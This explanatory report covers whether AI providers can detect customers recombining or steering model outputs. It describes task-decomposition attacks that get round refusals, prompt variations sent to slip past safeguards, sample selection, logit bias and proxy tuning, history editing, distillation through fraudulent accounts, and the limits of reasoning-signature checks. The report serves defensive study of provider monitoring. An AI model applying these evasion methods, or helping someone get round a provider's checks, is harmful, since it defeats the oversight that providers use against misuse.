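# Can an AI provider detect that its model's outputs are being recombined or steered from outside?

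## What does it mean for a deployed model to be one part of a larger system?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run large language models on their own servers and sell access to the models. These providers see the requests they receive and the answers they send back, but they don't see what customers do with the answers, because that happens on other computers.

Suppose three accounts each ask the same model for a short piece of code. One asks for a function that lists the files in a folder, another for a function that compresses a file, and the third for a function that uploads a file to a web address. Programmers often ask for such things, and the model helps all three. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who combines the functions into a backup tool or a program that copies documents off other people's computers. The provider's records could look the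 same in every case. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an abstract version in which the answers to requests A, B and C either end up in one place or stay apart. The wording, the accounts, the order and the provider's decisions are identical in both versions.

Answer pooling means combining such answers outside the provider's view. It produces a composite system, which someone else builds using the provider's model as one component among other models, programs or people. How much of this a provider could notice depends first on how customers access the model.

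### How a served model works for its customer

Some customers type into a chat window, but composite systems mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send requests over the internet in a fixed format and get answers back. Each request names the model and contains text, and it may also include settings. The text often begins with a system prompt containing the customer's standing instructions ("answer only with the letter of the correct option"), followed by the messages of the conversation.

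The model reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. To write an answer, it scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing the token is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random sampling is, and raising it makes unlikely tokens come up more often. The same request can therefore produce different answers, and Anthropic warns that this can happen even at temperature zero.

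By default, the model has no memory of earlier requests. A customer who wants a conversation has to store it and send all of it back with each new message, so the model works from the customer's copy. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, that copy can include messages attributed to the model that the customer wrote. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. As an exception, Anthropic is testing threads that keep a conversation on its own servers, though a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Both companies also handle the model's reasoning differently from ordinary text. OpenAI returns it in encrypted form by default, and Anthropic requires customers to send reasoning blocks back unchanged while the model is using tools.

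### Five kinds of composite use

A customer can split a task into parts, send them separately, perhaps from several accounts or to several companies' models, and pool the answers. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) cite a published threat report in which people who applied for remote jobs under false identities asked a model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed that combining models can enable misuse even when each model is safe on its own.

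A customer can make the same request many times, without dividing the task, and keep the answer that a test, a person or another model rates highest. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, lists a setting that returns up to 128 answers to a single request. Choosing among them can move the result far from the model's usual behaviour. If the model gives a certain kind of answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *N* independent samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A kind of answer with a 1 percent probability therefore appears at least once in 128 samples about 72 percent of the time. Programmers use this method to find code that passes their tests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a hostile version, in which attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards.

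A customer can also steer single tokens as the model generates them. OpenAI's API accepts a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that it adds to the score of a chosen token before sampling. A token's probability grows exponentially with its score, so even a small bias can matter. If two tokens have equal scores and no serious competitors, each has a 50 percent chance, and at temperature 1 a bias of 1 raises the favoured token's chance to about 73 percent. A bias of 100 in effect forces the token, and a bias of −100 in effect bans it. The same API can report the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, which a customer's program can use to decide what to ask for next. Another method is the prefill, an opening that the customer writes and the model has to continue.

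Providers have been closing some of these routes. Anthropic's models after the 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which earlier ones accept. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, notes in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the newer model ignores temperature and related sampling settings. OpenAI cautions that some of its reasoning models do not support every parameter. Much of what one can say about token-by-token steering therefore applies more to older models than to current ones.

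The customer also sends the conversation history, and so can shorten it, drop turns or rewrite them, including the turns attributed to the model. Much of this editing is routine. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a program that runs for hours has to replace old messages with summaries. Developers also write sample exchanges to show the model what format they want. But a customer can also insert an earlier answer that the model never gave, and the model will continue from it.

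The fifth kind is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It is a form of recombination because the training run combines thousands of separate answers into a model that carries over something from them, even though nobody assembles the answers into a program or a document. On the server, distillation looks much like a split task, with many requests that are unremarkable individually and may come from many accounts. It is the best documented of the five kinds because providers have a commercial reason to look for it. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

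Providers object to distillation only when it is unauthorised. OpenAI's API, for example, has a setting that stores outputs for use in the company's own distillation product. Unauthorised distillation is one form of model extraction, which means systematically querying a served model to copy it or some of its abilities.

Splitting a task and distilling a model both join answers from separate requests, so both are recombination. Selecting samples, biasing tokens and editing the history are external steering, because they let a customer change the output without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Real systems combine recombination and steering. A coding program, for example, may split a job, draw several samples for each part and summarise its own history.

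### What the provider sees and what it does not

Anything that a provider can observe for itself is a server-side signal. These signals include:

- the full text of each request, with its system prompt, the conversation as the customer sent it and any descriptions of tools that the model may call;
- the settings, such as the number of samples, the temperature or a token bias, where the model supports them;
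- the answer that the model produced, and the verdicts of the provider's own classifiers on request and answer;
- the time of the request, the account, and payment and network data;
- an identifier for the person behind the request, if the customer supplies one.

The provider does not see:

- whether the customer used an answer, threw it away, altered it or joined it to others;
- what the customer asked of other companies' models, or of a model on the customer's own machines;
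- whether two accounts with no payment, network or other data in common belong to the same person;
- what the customer wants the answer for, beyond what the request reveals.

One person may hold many accounts, and a company that builds a public application on the model may serve many people through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that such companies attach an identifier for each end user but does not require it. Without one, according to OpenRouter, all the requests reach the model's provider under a single account-level identity. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish two groupings. A "linkable group" is a set of requests that the provider can connect, and an "access coalition" is a party that can pool all the answers it receives. A linkable group may contain several coalitions or only part of one. The provider observes the linkable groups, but any harm depends on the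 coalitions.

A provider also has to keep what it sees so that it can compare today's request with last week's. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It leaves out the content of customers it has approved for "zero data retention". Many businesses need that promise, but it makes detection harder. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several. The company's answer is automated monitoring across related interactions that doesn't give its staff access to the content.

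Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero retention, on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 among the models under this rule and describes a temporary exception for some business customers. The amount of history available for judging a request therefore varies by provider, model and contract.

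### Being a component is normal

None of the five uses is in itself a sign of wrongdoing, and most commercial use of an API is composite in some way. An agent is a program that calls a model in a loop, carries out the actions the model proposes (running code, opening a web page) and sends back the results. Anthropic recommends its Messages API for this purpose. Document pipelines search a company's files, put the relevant passages in the request and store the answer in a database or pass it to another program. Routers such as OpenRouter let one customer use many companies' models, and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic through that one service. Composite use is growing. Anthropic (2026) reports that coding tasks keep moving from its chat application to automated workflows that use its API.

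Evaluation suites are the hardest case for a detector. A customer comparing models uses a script to send each one the same long list of test questions and record the answers. From the server, this is very hard to tell from distillation. Khilar built a detector for groups of accounts whose queries are unusual when taken together, and tested it on small groups of innocent accounts working through a public set of school mathematics problems. With either three accounts or ten, the detector fired in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Khilar concludes that it detects a coordinated shift of topic rather than extraction.

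Detecting recombination or steering therefore involves two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model is serving as a component, and whether the whole system does something the provider forbids.

A provider can often tell with some confidence whether its model is part of a larger system, because tool descriptions, machine-written prompts and round-the-clock traffic are hard to mistake for a person chatting. The answer will usually be yes, but that alone isn't grounds for suspicion, because the provider's best customers also use the model this way.

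The second is much harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a human deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Whether a use is deliberate and harmful depends on the person and on what happens after the answer has left the server. Sometimes the request makes this clear. Requests for the three functions do not, because each function has a matched benign request, an innocent request for the same help that the forbidden task needs. Such requests are not hard to find. Sun and colleagues assembled 91 tasks that models refuse when asked directly, determined that completing them takes 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and collected 11,393 benign requests for those pieces.

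### How to state what a detector achieves

Two numbers describe how well a detector separates its targets from everything else. Suppose a provider has 1,010 accounts, and ten of them are violating its terms by collecting answers to train another model. A detector flags eight of those ten, along with 20 of the 1,000 innocent accounts. Its true positive rate, or recall, is the share of real cases it flags, here 80 percent. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts it flags, here 2 percent. Neither number is enough alone, since a detector that flags every account has perfect recall.

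A detector's measured performance also depends on what is counted. Khilar counts weeks, so a success is a week with a campaign in which the detector fires. In one set of tests, the accounts it then singled out were nearly all guilty but made up only 12 to 31 percent of those taking part. Measured performance depends just as much on the choice of innocent cases. Sun and colleagues report false positives separately for matched benign requests and for ordinary unrelated traffic, and count a defence as usable only if it blocks at most 1 percent of the matched requests and 0.5 percent of the unrelated traffic. A rule that blocked every request for a file-upload function might not noticeably raise the false positive rate on unrelated traffic, but it would turn away every honest programmer who needed one.

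## What traces does each kind of recombination or steering leave on the server?

A detector can work only with the traces a use leaves in the provider's records. A trace is unavoidable if nobody can use the model in that way without leaving it, and probable if most customers leave it but some don't. Some uses leave no trace. Even an unavoidable trace is of little use if thousands of innocent customers leave it too. The table covers the five kinds of composite use, along with wrappers (programs that stand between a person and the model) and resale, either of which can accompany any of the five. The ratings are inferences from how the interfaces work, not experimental results.

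| Use | Trace on the server | Innocent use with the same trace | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a task within one account | Related requests close together in time | Building a program piece by piece | Probable |
| Splitting a task across unconnected accounts or companies | Nothing that ties the requests together | Strangers asking for common pieces of code | Absent |
| Choosing among samples | Many answers to the same or nearly the same prompt | Evaluations, retries, majority votes | Unavoidable for the extra answers, absent for the choice |
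| Setting a fixed token bias or a prefill | The bias or the opening text, in the request itself | Forced output formats, classification | Unavoidable |
| Steering token by token | Hundreds of requests with a growing shared beginning and tiny answers | Autocomplete | Unavoidable |
| Editing the history | Earlier turns that differ from what the provider sent | Summaries, sample exchanges | Probable, if the provider can compare |
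| Distillation | High volume and systematic coverage of a skill | Evaluation suites, bulk labelling of data | Probable |
| Wrapper | Constant templates, machine-written prompts | Almost any commercial application | Probable |
| Resale | Many people's habits in one account | A public application, a university, a router | Probable |
| Anything done after the last answer | None | Every use of the model | Absent |

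### Steering single tokens

Token-level steering leaves the clearest trace of the five. It relies on three features of an interface: log probabilities, logit bias and the prefill.

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token. A token with a probability of 1 has a log probability of 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has about −0.69, and less likely tokens have lower values. Programs use logarithms because they turn the product of the tokens' probabilities, which is the probability of the sequence, into a sum. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the sequence has a probability of 0.36, and the three log probabilities add up to about −1.02, the logarithm of 0.36. Asking for log probabilities doesn't change the answer, but it shows the customer what else the model might have written and how likely that was.

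Logit bias does change the answer. With token scores (logits) *z* and biases *b*, the chance of token *i* at temperature 1 is

p_i = e^(z_i + b_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j + b_j)

so a bias of *b* on a single token multiplies its odds by e^*b*. A token with a 1 percent chance has odds of 1 to 99. A bias of 5 multiplies those odds by about 148 and raises the chance to 60 percent. The bias stays the same throughout the answer, which makes it a blunt tool: it favours a word everywhere, including where the word makes no sense.

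Anthropic's 2025 guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip preambles, keep a character consistent in role-play and enforce formats such as JSON. Prefilling an opening brace is often enough to get JSON.

A fixed bias or a prefill is part of the request, so the provider can read it, but honest developers have ordinary reasons to use both. A program that sorts customer complaints may use a bias to restrict the answer to "billing", "delivery" or "other", and one that fills a database may use a prefill to keep every answer in the same format.

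Finer steering requires a fresh decision at every token, and proxy tuning illustrates the principle. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Alisa Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which changes a large model's behaviour using two versions of a small model, the original and one trained further for the desired behaviour. At each position, a program takes the large model's score for each token, adds the further-trained small model's score and subtracts the original small model's score. This is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the further-trained small model's probability to the original's, then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

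Suppose the large model gives token A 90 percent and token B 10 percent. The untrained small model rates them equally, and the trained one gives A 20 percent and B 80 percent. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the trained small model's to the untrained one's gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for A and 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 for B. After rescaling, A has 69 percent and B has 31 percent, so the combined output still favours A but gives B more weight than the large model did alone. Liu and colleagues applied the method to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, using small models a tenth of that size, and closed 88 percent of the gap between it and the version its developer had tuned directly. They also used it to update the knowledge of recent events in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI served only through its API.

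The small models run on the customer's own computer, where the provider can't see them. But to guide a long answer from the provider's large model, the customer has to get its probabilities for the next token, choose a token, append it to the text and ask again.

A 300-token answer to a 500-token prompt ordinarily takes one request with 500 input tokens. Producing the same answer one token at a time takes 300 requests. Each request includes the prompt and every token chosen so far, so the input grows from 500 tokens in the first request to 799 in the last. The total is 300 × 500 + (0 + 1 + … + 299) = 150,000 + 44,850 = 194,850 input tokens, about 390 times as many. At Anthropic's rates for Claude Fable 5.2 ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), the single request would cost 1.6 cents and the 300 requests about $1.57 before any discount for repeated text.

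A provider would easily see this pattern, because each request repeats the previous one and adds a single token, nearly always one the model has just proposed. Servers also routinely compare the beginnings of requests, since providers charge less for a beginning they have recently processed. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a diagnostic tool, launched in May 2026, that shows customers where a request's beginning differs from the previous turn's. The tool requires a fingerprint, which Anthropic stores only for customers who ask for the diagnosis.

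Autocomplete is the innocent use that looks most similar. An editor that suggests the next few words sends the text so far whenever the writer pauses and asks for a very short answer, so its requests also share a growing beginning. But a person writes most of the new text, at human speed, and sometimes deletes some of it, so a provider that looked at several requests together could probably tell the two apart. Agents' requests also share a growing beginning, but each step usually adds a whole message or the result of an action.

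Log probabilities also have uses unrelated to steering. Google promotes them for classification, predictive text input and checking answers that draw on retrieved documents. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes using them as a rough measure of confidence in a classification label. A program that does this would send many requests with one-word answers and log probabilities switched on. Unlike a steering program, it would have no reason to include the chosen word in its next request.

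### Which settings are still on offer

The strongest models no longer offer most of these features. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and log probabilities from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject requests to turn it off, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. This implies that only some of OpenAI's cheaper or older models still offer log probabilities, although OpenAI doesn't explicitly rule them out for the 6.2 models.

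It is less clear whether the newest models support logit bias. OpenAI still lists it in its API reference but cautions that support varies by model, and the GPT-6 guide doesn't mention it. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models in August 2025. The newest models probably don't support it either.

Anthropic has removed its settings one model generation at a time. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) reports that after the end of prefills, conversations that ended with a turn attributed to the model failed on Claude 4.6 and later models, sometimes without an error message. Agno, which makes tools for building agents, changed its software to add a user message automatically in such cases. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, unusual values of temperature and related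 sampling settings produce an error. Anthropic extended this restriction to Claude Sonnet 5 in June and to Claude Haiku 5.5, its model for high-volume work, in October. It also scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the remaining models from before the prefill change, for retirement on November 30.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also says that customers can't force the model to call a particular tool. According to the same guide, Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and this reasoning counts towards the limit on the answer's length. A request limited to one token would therefore reach its limit before any visible text appeared, so the token-by-token method would fail even if the model accepted a prefill.

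Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI, in July 2025. Users have since reported losing them. One user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message saying that two preview models no longer support the feature, which had worked until the day the error appeared. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, found the feature missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but working on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores the temperature setting and rejects a prefill. These accounts concern models older than Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026.

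One reason for caution about these settings is that they can expose part of the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used API access to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. A model's final layer turns an internal list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The list has perhaps a few thousand entries and the vocabulary tens of thousands, so however many sets of scores one collects, they contain only as many independent patterns as the list has entries. Counting the patterns gives the length of the list, and the patterns themselves give the layer, up to a change of coordinates. The API reported log probabilities for only a few top tokens, but a logit bias could lift any chosen token into that group, so the researchers could recover all the scores by using the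 two features together. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack.

This explains restrictions on combining log probabilities with logit bias, and perhaps the daily cap on log-probability requests mentioned in a Google error message that *Get logprobs at output token level* quotes. It doesn't explain the removal of temperature or the prefill. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide gives no reasons, but two seem plausible. First, probabilities give someone training a copy of the model more information than the text alone. Second, a model that reasons at length before answering has already made its important choices by the time a customer could interfere with individual words.

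Providers have replaced some of the lost control with forms of control that they run themselves. A customer can send a schema, which describes the fields an answer must contain, and the server makes the answer fit it. Anthropic recommends this instead of forcing a tool call, and the provider can read the schema to see what the customer has constrained.

When a provider removes a setting that customers use to steer a model, such as logit bias, that kind of steering stops and no longer appears in the logs. Requests that still set a logit bias are logged as failures, and most of them probably come from old code. Customers who want a different answer can still choose among whole answers or rewrite one afterwards, and both methods leave less evidence on the server than 300 requests in a row.

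### Sampling, editing, splitting and distilling

When a customer steers a model by choosing among samples, stronger steering leaves a larger trace. To have a 95 percent chance of getting a certain kind of answer at least once, the customer needs 29 samples if that kind of answer has a probability of 10 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent, and 2,995 if it is 0.1 percent. The provider's servers generate all of these samples, whether the customer requests many at once or sends the same prompt repeatedly. Steering a model far from its usual behaviour this way is therefore hard to hide if all the requests come from a single account.

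But customers often repeat requests for innocent reasons. Evaluation suites run each question several times to measure how much the answers vary. Some programs send a question five times and use the majority answer, and almost all programs retry after a network failure. None of these customers is looking for a rare answer, but the provider sees only the repeated requests.

The customer chooses an answer on their own side, but the provider can sometimes see the choice later, because a customer who continues the conversation has to send back the answer they kept. A provider with the earlier answers in its logs could then see which of 50 samples the customer kept, and over many conversations it could look for what those answers have in common. For a programmer, the kept answers would probably be the ones that worked.

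When a customer edits the conversation history, the assistant turns they send no longer match the answers the model gave. The provider can detect this only if it kept those answers or attached something to them that it can check later, as Anthropic does with the reasoning blocks of its newest models.

The pieces of a split task appear together in the provider's logs only if they come from one account or from accounts the provider can link. Even then, a monitor may not recognize them as parts of the same task.

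Models have also begun to split tasks on their own initiative, which adds to the legitimate traffic that a detector must distinguish from misuse. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to divide work among subagents, which are further copies of a model that handle parts of a job in parallel. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 at its higher effort settings used subagents to review its own work on tasks where its predecessor had not. Anthropic also offers "dynamic workflows", in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results, for example to review hundreds of documents. All of this is recombination, and with dynamic workflows it happens on the provider's own servers. A detector that has learned what normal splitting looks like could easily be wrong within months, even if no customer's intentions had changed.

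Distillation leaves a large volume of queries covering a wide range of inputs, which statistical tests on the query stream can look for. Occasionally a single request is enough to detect it. Since June 2026, Anthropic's models have been able to decline requests under the label "reasoning_extraction", which covers violations of its ban on reverse engineering and duplicating the model's outputs. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for these refusals even when the model had written nothing, saying this category was among those with few false positives, but its announcement gave no figures. The label applies only to requests that reveal their purpose, and someone collecting ordinary answers to ordinary questions doesn't need to send such requests.

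### Wrappers and resale

A wrapper sends requests in a regular pattern. Each one starts with the same long instructions, with a customer's question or a document inserted at the same place, and the requests continue through the night. Providers encourage developers to keep the opening constant by charging less for repeated text. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, but $0.20 per million for tokens it can reuse from the beginning of an earlier request.

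In some composite systems another model writes each request. These requests are harder to recognise than templates because no two are alike. Fluent, evenly structured prose may suggest a machine, but many people now ask a model to polish their own prompts. Mistakes don't prove that a person wrote the prompt, since OpenAI warns that messages between GPT-6 agents may contain grammar and spacing errors. Even if a provider were sure that a model wrote a prompt, it usually couldn't tell whose model it was.

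Resale mixes different customers' requests together under the same accounts. In 2026, Okta, which sells login software, investigated services that offer cheap access to Anthropic's models. One service openly explained that it could charge 5 to 15 percent of the official price because it pooled accounts that came with free credit from Amazon's cloud business and sent each customer's request through one of them. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

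Such a pool makes the provider's records less reliable, because one account contains the work of many strangers and one customer's work may be spread across many accounts. The provider can notice variety in a week-old account, such as several human languages, unrelated subjects, different programming habits and no common working hours. A university or a public chat application has the same variety, so the account's age and free credit are better clues than anything in the text.

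The pool's operator sees everything that passes through it. Okta points out that these services have an incentive to collect prompts and answers, which they can sell or use for distillation. Because the prompts would come from people doing real work, they would lack the systematic coverage that distinguishes a distillation campaign, so the provider might find the reseller without learning about the training.

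In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform, gateway or reseller declare which end customer each request is for. Anthropic can then restrict one customer without affecting the rest of the platform. When a business cooperates, Anthropic doesn't have to infer which customer a request is for, but operators of fraudulent account pools have no reason to declare this.

### After the last answer

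A customer's second request may show the provider what they did after the first. Suppose one person asked for all three functions in the earlier example, which list, compress and upload files, and joined them into a program. If the program fails, the person may paste the whole program into a new request and ask for help with the error. The provider then sees the parts together for the first time. Agents constantly send back the results of their actions, because the model needs the result of one action to propose the next.

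The server receives nothing more after it sends the last answer, whether the customer runs that answer, publishes it or trains another model on it. If the joined program works the first time, the server's records end with three short pieces of code.

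## Can a provider verify that a conversation comes back unaltered?

When a conversation continues, the customer sends back the provider's earlier answers and may have edited them. The provider could check them against its own copy, but some customers' contracts forbid it to keep one. It could instead hold the conversation on its server so that the customer doesn't resend it, as Anthropic does with the message threads it is testing. According to Anthropic's *Make long-running agents faster with message threads* (2026), the first request contains the whole conversation, and each later one contains only the new messages and the ID of the previous response. The customer therefore can't alter earlier messages while the thread lasts. But Anthropic built threads for speed (they cut the median wait for the first token by about 35 percent on requests of 500,000 to a million tokens), and when one expires,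 the customer's program starts another by sending its own copy of everything. OpenAI also lets a request refer to an earlier response by its ID, and tells developers to send the full input again if the server can't find that response.

A provider that relies on the customer's copy of a conversation can check that copy for changes without storing the conversation, if its earlier answer included a code that only the provider could have computed.

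### How a keyed tag works

Cryptographers call this kind of check message authentication. The provider uses a secret key to compute a short tag from a text. Anyone can store the text and the tag, but only someone with the key can compute the right tag for a different text.

Suppose a customer runs a weather assistant. The system prompt is "Answer in one sentence", the only tool looks up forecasts, the user asks "Will it rain in Paris?", and the model's reasoning is that it should look up Paris. For the sake of the example, let the server turn these four parts into the numbers 12, 5, 40 and 33, and let its secret key be 17. It multiplies the four numbers by rising powers of the key and adds the results:

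12 × 17 + 5 × 17² + 40 × 17³ + 33 × 17⁴ = 2,954,362

The tag is 11, the remainder after dividing by 101. The server sends the reasoning and the tag to the customer and can then delete its copy of the conversation.

On the next turn the customer sends everything back, and the server repeats the calculation. If nothing has changed, it gets 11 again. If the customer has replaced "Paris" with "Rome", the third number might be 41. The sum becomes 2,959,275, the remainder is 76, and the check fails. The customer doesn't know the key, so they can't work out that the edited version needs a tag of 76.

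This toy tag would be useless in practice. It has only 101 possible values, so a random guess would succeed about one time in a hundred, and an attacker could work out the key from a few examples. The widely used HMAC-SHA-256 method processes every character of the text and produces a 256-bit tag, which nobody could realistically guess.

A tag doesn't hide the text it protects, so providers that want to keep the model's reasoning secret also encrypt it. Standard methods can encrypt one part of a message while authenticating the rest, so the server can refuse to use the hidden reasoning if the visible text around it has changed. This explanation of tags and encryption covers only the general principle, and providers' actual systems may differ. In 2025, Anthropic was already returning a "signature" with each piece of reasoning. Its documentation explains what the current check covers but not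 the cryptography behind it.

### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic calls its reasoning blocks "thinking blocks" and its check on them "preserved thinking". Its help article *Preserved thinking* presents the check as a defence against distillation, because distillers commonly alter earlier turns of a conversation. The check is one of several measures that, according to early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

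When a customer sends a thinking block back, the API checks that the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before it have not changed since the model produced it. The customer may add to the end of the conversation but not change anything earlier. The table shows the main cases, drawn from the help article and Anthropic's developer guide of the same title.

| What the customer sends | What the API does |
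|---|---|
| The same conversation with new messages at the end | Accepts it, and the model can use its earlier reasoning |
| A changed system prompt, tool or message before a block | Returns an error, or drops the affected blocks if the customer has chosen that option |
| A block that the current model can't read | Drops the block for that request, without an error |
| A block from an unlinked account, on some models | Drops the block, without an error |
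| The visible text with the thinking blocks removed | Accepts it, and the model works without that reasoning |

If a customer chooses to have blocks dropped, the model answers without access to its earlier reasoning. The response lists what the API left out, so a developer can find the edit that caused the mismatch.

Anthropic started with new accounts, where it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. An older account can therefore still edit the history on Opus 5.5 and keep the reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every account.

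On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organisation. This restriction is meant to protect privacy, since a block may contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript and someone could share it by accident. It is also meant to make it harder for distillers to continue their transcripts in a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

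This rule may also help Anthropic connect accounts. According to the developer guide, the API can leave out a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing, which implies that the API can identify that account. If a banned account's block turned up in another account, Anthropic would have evidence that a transcript had passed between the two, even if they shared no payment or network data. That wouldn't prove that one person owned both, since people also share transcripts with colleagues.

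### What OpenAI and Google check

OpenAI also ties encrypted reasoning to the customer that received it. In the forum thread *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent reached a usage limit, switched from a ChatGPT login to an API key and couldn't continue the session. OpenAI's API rejected the request because, according to the error message, the organisation ID in the encrypted content didn't match. Anthropic's API would have dropped the reasoning and continued.

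OpenAI also checks the order of a conversation to some extent. In its specification, quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, OpenAI asks customers who manage their own history to include the reasoning items in later requests. The developer ammario (2025) got an error because a reasoning item arrived without the item that had originally followed it. So OpenAI has checked where reasoning came from and whether the item after it was present, but neither error shows whether it also compares the wording of the earlier messages, as Anthropic does.

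Google's models return "thought signatures", which Google's *Thought signatures* describes as encrypted representations of the model's internal thought process. Customers should return them exactly as received. Gemini 3 models reject a request if a function call (the model's request to use a tool) lacks a required signature. They also reject signatures they can't validate, as an error message in *Gemini 3 "Thought signature is not valid"* shows.

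But the strict check covers little of the conversation. Google applies it only to function calls in the current turn, which begins with the user's latest ordinary message, and doesn't validate earlier turns. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first carries a signature. Google says it requires signatures because they improve the model's performance with function calls, and doesn't mention distillation. The rules suit that purpose, because a model in the middle of a task needs its recent reasoning most. But the check wouldn't detect that a customer had rewritten an answer from an earlier turn. The documentation describes Gemini 3, so Gemini 4 may work differently.

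Of the three companies, only Anthropic documents a check on the whole preceding conversation.

### What a failed check proves

Most of the traces in the previous section require the provider to decide how suspicious a pattern must be before it acts, but a keyed tag needs no such threshold. The check passes only if every character before the block is unchanged. For the narrow question of whether the text is the same, the true positive rate is close to 100 percent and the false positive rate is close to zero, as long as the system works.

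Verification doesn't always work. In January 2026, before preserved thinking existed, customers who may not have edited anything received errors about invalid signatures when they moved conversations between Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between the platforms as a temporary remedy. OpenAI's organisation check caused similar trouble for load balancing, which spreads requests over several accounts or regions so that none becomes overloaded. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how follow-up requests failed when LiteLLM, their company's gateway software, sent them to a deployment in a different organisation from the one that had produced the reasoning. In the forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer blamed similar failures on a Google tool that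 seemed to strip the signatures before saving conversations to a database.

A passed check shows that the text before a thinking block hasn't changed since the model produced that block, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. A developer can open a conversation with three sample exchanges and write both sides of them. The model's first thinking block is then tied to those invented answers, which pass every later check as long as the developer doesn't change them. Anthropic's guide also explains how a customer can add a turn from another company's model to the end of a conversation as ordinary text, which leaves Claude's earlier reasoning valid. A conversation can pass the check even if half of its answers come from a competitor's model.

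A conversation built by choosing among samples would also pass the check. If a customer draws 50 answers to the same question and continues from the best one, that answer's history is intact, because all 50 branches started from the same text. The check doesn't cover the 49 discarded answers.

The check works only when the conversation includes a thinking block, which is its biggest limit. If someone copies a visible answer into a new conversation, with or without changes, the server receives ordinary text with nothing attached to verify. This matters little for Anthropic's purpose of protecting the reasoning, because a conversation without thinking blocks contains no hidden reasoning to extract. But it means preserved thinking can't serve as a general test of whether customers have altered the model's answers.

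### Honest reasons to edit a conversation

A failed check doesn't show why the customer changed the text. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses, and it thinks developers most often need to adapt their software because of compaction, which shortens a long conversation history.

Suppose an agent has worked through 100 turns and is running out of room in its context window. The customer's program replaces turns 1 to 80 with a summary and keeps turns 81 to 100 word for word. All the thinking blocks in those last 20 turns still fail verification, because the model produced them after reading the full text that the summary replaced.

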